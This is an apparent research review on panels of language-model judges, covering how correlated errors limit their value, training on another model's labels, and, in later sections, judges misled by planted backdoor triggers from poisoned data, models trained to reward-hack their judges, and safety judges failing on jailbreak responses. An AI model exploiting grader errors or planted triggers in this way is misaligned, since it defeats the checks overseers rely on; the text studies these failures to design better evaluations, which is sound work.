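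Disagreement is therefore useful even between judges that share many errors. *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026) reaches the same conclusion from running many models on the same software tasks. In one case, a model's incorrect translation of a piece of code passed its checks. The researchers found the error only because a second model, which they were trying out to save money, produced different output.

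The reliability of agreement between models depends heavily on the material. In the study by Gorbett and colleagues, less than 3% of the simple factual claims that two models both accepted were false, far below the shares on the harder datasets.

A model's agreement with itself can be almost useless as a sign that its answer is correct. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 answers that 53 participants in a graduate course had collected from three GPT-4.1 models, with 50 answers per question each time. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer was positive in every test but ranged only from 0.20 to 0.59. GPT-4.1, the largest of the three, gave the same answer at least 80% of the time on 77% of GPQA questions, and 48% of those answers were wrong, compared with 52% of its majority answers across all GPQA questions. High agreement was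 more informative for the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, whose error rate was 42% overall and 28% when agreement was high.

Ding also compared GPT-4.1 with three Claude models on 46 of the questions. GPT-4.1 and Claude Haiku 4.5 were both wrong on 15 and chose the same wrong option on 10 of them, compared with about five expected by chance. The results for Claude Sonnet 4.6 were similar. GPT-4.1 agreed with each Claude model on 22 to 29 questions. Between a third and a half of the answers it shared with Haiku or Sonnet were wrong, as were about a quarter of those it shared with Claude Opus 4.7. The samples are small, and Ding notes that a few of the questions may be ambiguous or have wrong answer keys.

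Models can also agree with one another more than they agree with humans. In *Agreement Is Not Validity* (2026), three models classified students' difficulties in 100 excerpts from mathematics tutoring. Their kappa with one another was 0.755 to 0.781, but their kappa with the labels the human raters agreed on was 0.524 to 0.597. The models' errors tended to be in the same direction. However, the two human raters had a kappa of only about 0.59 before they resolved their disagreements, so where the models differed from the human labels in the same way, some of their readings may be defensible.

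A second model can help identify wrong answers without judging them directly. Gorbett and Jana (2026), in *Cross-Model Disagreement as a Label-Free Correctness Signal*, had one model answer a question, then used the probabilities a second model assigned to each word or part of a word to measure how unlikely the answer was. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, this measure separated wrong answers from right ones with an average AUROC of 0.73, compared with 0.59 for the first model's own uncertainty. A second model of the same size but from another family worked as well as a much stronger one on MMLU. On trivia questions, a stronger second model helped, and the method failed when both models lacked the same knowledge. On school mathematics, having the second model write its own answer and comparing the two answers worked far better (0.90 against 0.62), but required more computation.

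### Training on another model's labels

Differences between models can also help when one of them labels the other's training data. Goel and colleagues studied weak-to-strong training, where a weak model is trained on a task and then labels new examples to train a stronger model. They used four weak models with 1 to 3 billion parameters and three strong ones with 7 to 9 billion, on 15 language tasks.

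The strong models started at an average accuracy of 75.1%, and the models that labelled their training data scored 79.2%. After training on those labels, the strong models reached 82.5%, higher than the labellers. Training on correct labels would have brought them to 86.3%.

The strong model gained more on tasks where its errors differed from the labeller's. The correlation between the gain and the two models' similarity, as measured by CAPA, was −0.85. Much of this correlation reflects the accuracy gap between the models, because a model that starts far behind its labeller has more to learn. With the gap held constant, the correlation was −0.35, so similarity accounted for about 12% of the remaining variation. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that this doesn't establish causation, which would require making a model less similar to its labeller without making it less capable.

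They also looked at test items that the labeller got right but a strong model trained on correct labels got wrong. The strong model trained on the labeller's verdicts got 42% of these right. They interpret this as knowledge passed on by the labeller, though some of those successes could be luck.

These experiments used one labeller at a time. Liu instead trained models only on solutions that matched a panel's majority answers. On MATH-500, this raised the accuracy of a model with 1.5 billion parameters by 4.5 points, compared with 1.5 points from training on the model's own majority answers and 5.5 from training on correct answers. A model with 7 billion parameters gained no more from the panel (8.5 points) than from its own majority answers (9.0 points), and it gained 10.5 points from correct answers. Liu trained each version only once.

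### When a panel beats its best member

For a majority of three judges with two possible verdicts, the condition is simple. If A is the best judge, then

gain over A = share of items where A is wrong and B and C are right − share where A is right and B and C are wrong

Suppose A is right on 900 of 1,000 items, and B and C make their errors independently of A.

| Accuracy of B and C | φ between B and C | A's errors corrected | A's right verdicts overturned | Net change |
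|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 0 | 64 | 36 | +28 |
| 80% | 0.4 | 70 | 94 | −23 |
| 88% | 0.4 | 82 | 51 | +31 |

Correlation between the two weaker judges is enough to turn the panel's gain into a loss, but the panel can still help if they are nearly as accurate as A. If they also share A's errors, they will correct fewer of them. Similar accuracy is therefore the first thing to look for in a panel's members. Liu accepts that voting does not beat a clearly stronger member. When four models wrote programs, their consensus passed the tests 90.9% of the time, while the best model alone passed 93.3% of the time.

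When a question has more than two possible answers, the correct one can win a panel's vote without a majority if the wrong votes are split. This happens often in competition mathematics, where many different wrong answers are possible. It can't happen with pass-or-fail verdicts, so the gains from using panels to solve problems are likely to overstate what the same models would gain as judges.

A mixed panel also can't help much when few mistakes are left to correct. On GSM8K, Qwen's most common answer was already right on 96.7% of problems, and no selection method could have exceeded 97.9%, so Liu's panel added only half a percentage point.

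## Errors on ordinary data and errors under attack

Most measurements so far come from ordinary data, meaning items that nobody has built or altered to mislead a judge. People also use panels where someone may be trying to deceive the judges. A low φ on ordinary data gives little assurance in that setting, because each value of φ describes a pair of judges on a particular set of items, and an attacker can choose the items.

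### A trigger that misleads both judges

Suppose two judges err independently on 5% of ordinary items. Both also have a hidden flaw: they always return the wrong verdict when an item contains a trigger, such as a particular phrase. One item in 10,000 contains it. In a sample of 10,000 items, the judges will share about 25 errors by chance and one more because of the trigger. The covariance of their errors is 0.0001 × 0.9999 × 0.95² = 0.00009, so

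φ = 0.00009 / (0.05 × 0.95) = 0.002

It would take about a million labelled items for a φ this small to be two standard errors above zero. The table shows results for the same two judges as the trigger becomes more common.

| Items with the trigger | Each judge's error rate | Joint errors in 10,000 items | φ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | 5.0% | 26 | 0.002 |
| 1% | 6.0% | 125 | 0.16 |
| 10% | 14.5% | 1,023 | 0.66 |
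| 50% | 52.5% | 5,013 | 0.90 |
| 100% | 100% | 10,000 | none |

In the last row, φ is undefined because both judges are wrong on every item. Yet the second judge is least useful here, and this is the relevant row when an attacker knows the trigger and puts it in every item.

### A trigger that misleads one judge

Conversely, judges that tend to make the same errors on ordinary data can respond differently to an attack. Suppose that judges A and B are each wrong on 5% of ordinary items, with a correlation (φ) of 0.4 between their errors. Only A was trained on poisoned data, meaning examples that someone altered to plant a flaw that a trigger activates. The trigger makes A fail every time and has no effect on B. *Security in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Al Masoud, Anju and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 45 studies, includes poisoned training data among the ways to corrupt a judge.

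A and B are both wrong on 2.15% of ordinary items, so B exposes 57% of A's errors by disagreeing. B is still wrong on only 5% of items with the trigger, so it exposes 95% of A's errors there. Despite the high φ, B is a better check on A under this attack than on ordinary data.

If a third judge like B were added, a majority vote would be wrong on 7.9% of the items with the trigger, because A always fails on them and an error by either of the other two makes the majority wrong. If B and the third judge erred independently, the vote would be wrong on 9.8%. Correlation between the two sound judges helps slightly here because their errors fall on fewer items.

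A panel that averages scores has less protection. If two judges give a response 7 and 8 and a corrupted one gives it 0, the mean is 5 but the median is 7. In *RoPoLL*, Acharya, Pan and Verkhovsky (2026) propose the geometric median, the point with the smallest total distance to all the judges' scores. It limits the damage as long as fewer than half of the judges are corrupted. It outperformed the mean by about 19% when simulated judges gave scores that were plausible on each criterion but wrong in combination. The mean was better when the judges' errors were only random noise. Acharya and colleagues created the corruption themselves by replacing scores from 13 real judges, so their tests can't show how often a real attack would corrupt more than half of a panel.

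### Where the corruption enters

Corruption in one developer's private training data may leave other developers' judges unharmed, as in the second example, but corruption in a public source can reach several developers at once because their training data overlap. Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) found in *Phantom Transfer* that one poisoned fine-tuning dataset could affect models from several developers, whereas an earlier effect of this kind had stayed within one model family. However, they planted opinions in general-purpose models and did not test whether poisoned judges would misjudge the same items.

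Judges can also share a weakness that nobody planted. Responses that mislead one developer's judge often mislead judges from other developers. *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) reports this for responses that people designed to mislead judges, and Liu, Yu and colleagues found it for responses that a model learned to produce in training, in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training* (2026).

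Some weaknesses affect only a few judges. *Which Loopholes Get Found?* (Lyu, Zhao and Qin, 2026) tested seven judges on 14 kinds of answer that contained no real mathematical work. One judge accepted each kind on at most 0.4% of problems. Another accepted one kind on 63% of problems, while the model it was fine-tuned from accepted that kind on 13%. Fine-tuning can therefore make a mild weakness severe, so even closely related models can differ in how often they make the same mistake.

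Whether a model in training exploits a weakness in its judge also depends on how often the model happens to produce answers that trigger the weakness. Lyu and colleagues multiplied the rate at which the starting model gave each kind of answer by the rate at which the judge accepted it. The model learned to exploit its judge in 12 of the 36 main runs, and in all 12 it first exploited the kind with the highest product. The judge's acceptance rate alone identified that kind in only six of the 12. The researchers had made these answers more common in the starting model, because otherwise no exploitation appeared within 300 training steps.

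For a panel that requires unanimity, the corresponding rate is how often all members accept that kind of answer, and a φ measured on ordinary responses does not give that rate.

### Common-mode error and reward hacking

Training or searching against a panel's score favours responses that the panel overrates. The result is reward hacking, in which a model raises its score by exploiting the grader's mistakes instead of doing the task better. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (Afrin and Shihab, August 2026) identifies which of a panel's mistakes a model can exploit in this way.

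They treat each judge's score as the sum of the response's true quality, a constant offset for that judge and prompt, and an error that depends on the response. In the simplest version, the error has a part c that all the judges share and a part u that is each judge's own. These parts are independent of one another, and u has the same variance for every judge. For J judges,

variance of the panel's average error = Var(c) + Var(u) / J

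expected disagreement = Var(u) × (J − 1) / J

Disagreement here is the average squared distance of the judges' scores from their mean, after removing any differences between their offsets. The shared part c is the common-mode error. It contributes the same amount to the first formula for every J and does not appear in the second.

If nine judges have Var(u) = 0.5 and no common-mode error, the variance of the panel's average error is 0.06. If Var(c) is also 0.5, that variance is 0.56, ten times as large. The expected disagreement is 0.44 in both cases.

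No calculation on the scores alone can reveal common-mode error, which is error that all the judges share. If five judges all give a response 8, its quality may be 8, or it may be 6 with every judge overrating it by 2. Afrin and Shihab prove the general result by adding any amount to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error, which leaves all the scores unchanged. Finding common-mode error therefore requires evidence from outside the panel or extra assumptions about how the errors arise.

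They then consider a model that writes K responses to a prompt, of which the panel picks the one with the highest average score. The expected amount by which the panel overrates its pick is at most

average offset + √(2v ln K)

where v measures the spread of the panel's average error. The expected loss of quality, compared with the best of the K responses, is at most twice the square-root term. Going from 2 responses to 32 multiplies that term by 2.2.

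If the judges' errors have equal variances and a correlation of 0.4, nine judges reduce the term by 32% compared with one judge, and an unlimited number would reduce it by only 37%. If the errors were independent, nine judges would reduce it by 67%.

These bounds require scores on a common scale, candidate responses from a known distribution, and extreme errors that are no more common than under a normal distribution. A second version lets the model adapt its responses to earlier scores, but only if extreme errors remain just as rare. Afrin and Shihab do not extend the result to full training runs in which that condition can fail. The shared trigger in the first example could cause such a failure. It adds almost nothing to the variance on ordinary items, but a model could discover it and use it in every response.

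In simulations with normally distributed errors, the results stayed below the bounds in all 120 settings, as expected, because the simulated data met the assumptions. The main test on real judges used all 31 possible panels drawn from five reward models, from three families, to choose among up to 32 answers to each school mathematics problem. With 32 answers, choosing by the average of all five models gave a correct answer on 10% of the 120 test problems, although about 37% of the problems had a correct answer among the 32.

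Panels of five judges picked correct answers 2.8 percentage points more often than the average single judge (interval 0.3 to 5.8) and overrated their picks less. No other way of combining the scores was clearly better than the plain average at picking correct answers. This is a narrow test, because the model that wrote the answers was right only 3% of the time, but the results are consistent with the theory that a panel reduces the problem without removing it.

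### Training against judges from several families

*More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026) comes closest to measuring how training changes shared error. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters answered school mathematics problems, judged its own answers without a reference answer, and was then trained to prefer the kind it had accepted. On 1,319 test problems, it accepted 72% of its answers before training and 94% after, while the share that were correct stayed at about 20%.

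Zhou then gave the answers to judges from two other families not used in the training. The table shows how many of the wrong answers each judge accepted. The last row is the product of the three judges' rates.

| Judge | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 65.1% | 90.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 48.0% | 56.8% |
| Gemma 3 12B | 76.4% | 91.8% |
| All three | 43.8% | 55.2% |
| All three, if independent | 23.9% | 47.2% |

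These figures come from the mildest of three training runs. Averaged over all three runs, unanimous acceptance reached 65%.

After training, φ on the wrong answers was between 0.29 and 0.38 for the three pairs of judges. Zhou gives no φ from before training, but the table sets a minimum for one pair. Qwen and Llama must both have accepted at least the 43.8% of wrong answers that all three judges accepted. If they had been independent, they would both have accepted 0.651 × 0.480 = 31.2%. So

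φ ≥ (0.438 − 0.312) / √(0.651 × 0.349 × 0.480 × 0.520) = 0.53

For Qwen and Llama, φ therefore fell during training, from at least 0.53 to at most 0.38, while the share of wrong answers that both accepted rose. The two judges shared more errors because each had become easier to fool. Someone who monitored only φ would have thought the pair was becoming a better check.

In a separate test on 128 problems, Zhou trained the model to satisfy all three judges at once. The share of wrong answers that all three accepted rose from 41% to 73%, while accuracy did not change, so requiring three families to agree did not prevent reward hacking. A larger Qwen judge not used in training also accepted more of the wrong answers, up from 56% to 85%.

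These conditions were unusually favourable to reward hacking. The answer format discouraged written reasoning, so the model kept getting about four in five problems wrong. When the model could reason at length, it was right far more often, and the gap between acceptance and accuracy after training was only 9 to 13 points. When a Gemma model replaced the Qwen model in training, acceptance rose in three of five runs. All the judges were also much smaller than the best current models.

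Changing the procedure helped more than changing the judge. The Qwen judge still accepted 71.9% of the wrong answers when told to work out the problem for itself, but only 1.2% when it had to write down its own answer before comparing. Writing an answer first depends on the judge being able to solve the problem, and it made the weakest judge slightly worse at assessing code.

Judges from different families also differ in how often a model trained against them can mislead them. Wang (2026), in *Who Sets the Pace of Judge Hacking?*, trained a small model separately against judges with 7 or 8 billion parameters from three families. Late in training, the Qwen judge accepted 47% of wrong answers, the Llama judge 76% and the OLMo judge 89%. A panel that requires unanimity can't accept more wrong answers than its strictest member does, so one judge that is hard to mislead could protect it. But the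 Qwen judge was tested on answers from a model trained against that judge alone, and a model trained against a whole panel might mislead it more often.

Researchers also use mixed panels to detect reward hacking. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares the training judge's verdicts with the unanimous verdicts of GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, and calls this panel a stronger reference but not ground truth. The comparison can reveal mistakes that only the training judge makes. If the model being trained exploits an error that all four judges share, its scores from the training judge and the panel will both rise, and the gap between them won't reveal the error.

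### Safety judges on adversarial material

*A Coin Flip for Safety* (March 2026) tested four specialised safety judges on responses to harmful requests. Some requests were direct, and others used known techniques to get past a model's refusals. People labelled 6,642 responses from four models as harmful or harmless. On a subset with equal numbers of each, the judges did only slightly better than guessing, which would be right half the time.

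Moving a threshold could not correct these judges, unlike the essay judges that marked everything too low. On one model's responses, a judge called JailJudge ranked a harmful response above a harmless one 48% to 64% of the time, depending on the type of attack.

The judges tended to be wrong on the same items. When the other three judges were all wrong, one judge's accuracy fell from 54% to 17%, another's from 59% to 30% and a third's from 51% to 23%. If the errors had been independent, accuracy would have stayed the same. For several kinds of harmful request, the judges agreed almost unanimously but were consistently wrong, and their average scores did not clearly match the human ratings.

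The way the researchers chose the responses probably exaggerates both findings. To save effort, they had people label only responses that another automated judge had rated harmful. At least one judge had therefore misclassified every harmless response in the data before the test began. Direct requests were also among the hardest cases for one of the four models, so the attacks can't be the whole explanation.

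These figures pool harmful and harmless responses, so some of the overlap may come from a shared lean towards one verdict. At least two of the four judges are also built on Meta's Llama models. The study is good evidence that agreement between these judges is unreliable on this material. But it did not test them on comparable ordinary responses, so it can't show whether their errors became more correlated under attack.

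### Measuring the same judges on both kinds of data

None of these studies reports φ for the same judges on both ordinary and deliberately corrupted items. Kohli measured it only on ordinary data, and Zhou measured it only after training, with different judges. The minimum of 0.53 derived above covers one pair of judges in one run. The studies also don't show how often judges from several developers would fail together on a trigger planted in a source they all used. It is therefore unknown whether a pair with a low φ on ordinary data is any less likely to fail together under attack.

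An evaluation could test this with one panel of, say, nine judges from several developers and 1,000 items whose correct verdicts a program can check. Each item would have an ordinary version and several corrupted ones. Some corrupted versions would contain a trigger planted in one judge's fine-tuning data, and others would contain a trigger planted in training data shared by several judges. In a third set, the responses would come from a model trained to raise the panel's score. Copies of the judges trained without the poisoned data would grade the same items, to show how many errors the altered text causes by itself.

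The researchers would have to check that each alteration left the correct verdict unchanged. They should also avoid taking the gold labels from another language model. Afrin and Shihab prove that random errors in such a reference look exactly like a common-mode error in the panel. When they compared two possible reference models from different families, the models' scores correlated at 0.42 on school mathematics and −0.21 on open-ended prompts.

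The results should include every judge's error rate, φ for every pair of judges, the share of items that both judges in a pair get wrong, and the error rate of the panel's vote, all broken down by item version and correct verdict. φ alone is not enough, because it is undefined when a judge gets every item wrong and can fall while shared errors increase.

The main question would be whether the pairs with the highest φ on ordinary items also fail together most often on corrupted ones, after adjusting for each judge's error rate. If they do, ordinary data can help in choosing a panel that resists attack. But each judge appears in eight of the 36 pairs, so a firm answer would probably require more judges.

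Such an evaluation would still cover only the kinds of corruption its designers had thought of. If a trigger occurs once in 10,000 ordinary items, a random sample of 30,000 has a 95% chance of including it at least once, but would contain only about three items with it. Joint failures on those items would be hard to notice, because two independent judges with 5% error rates would both be wrong on about 75 items in the sample anyway.
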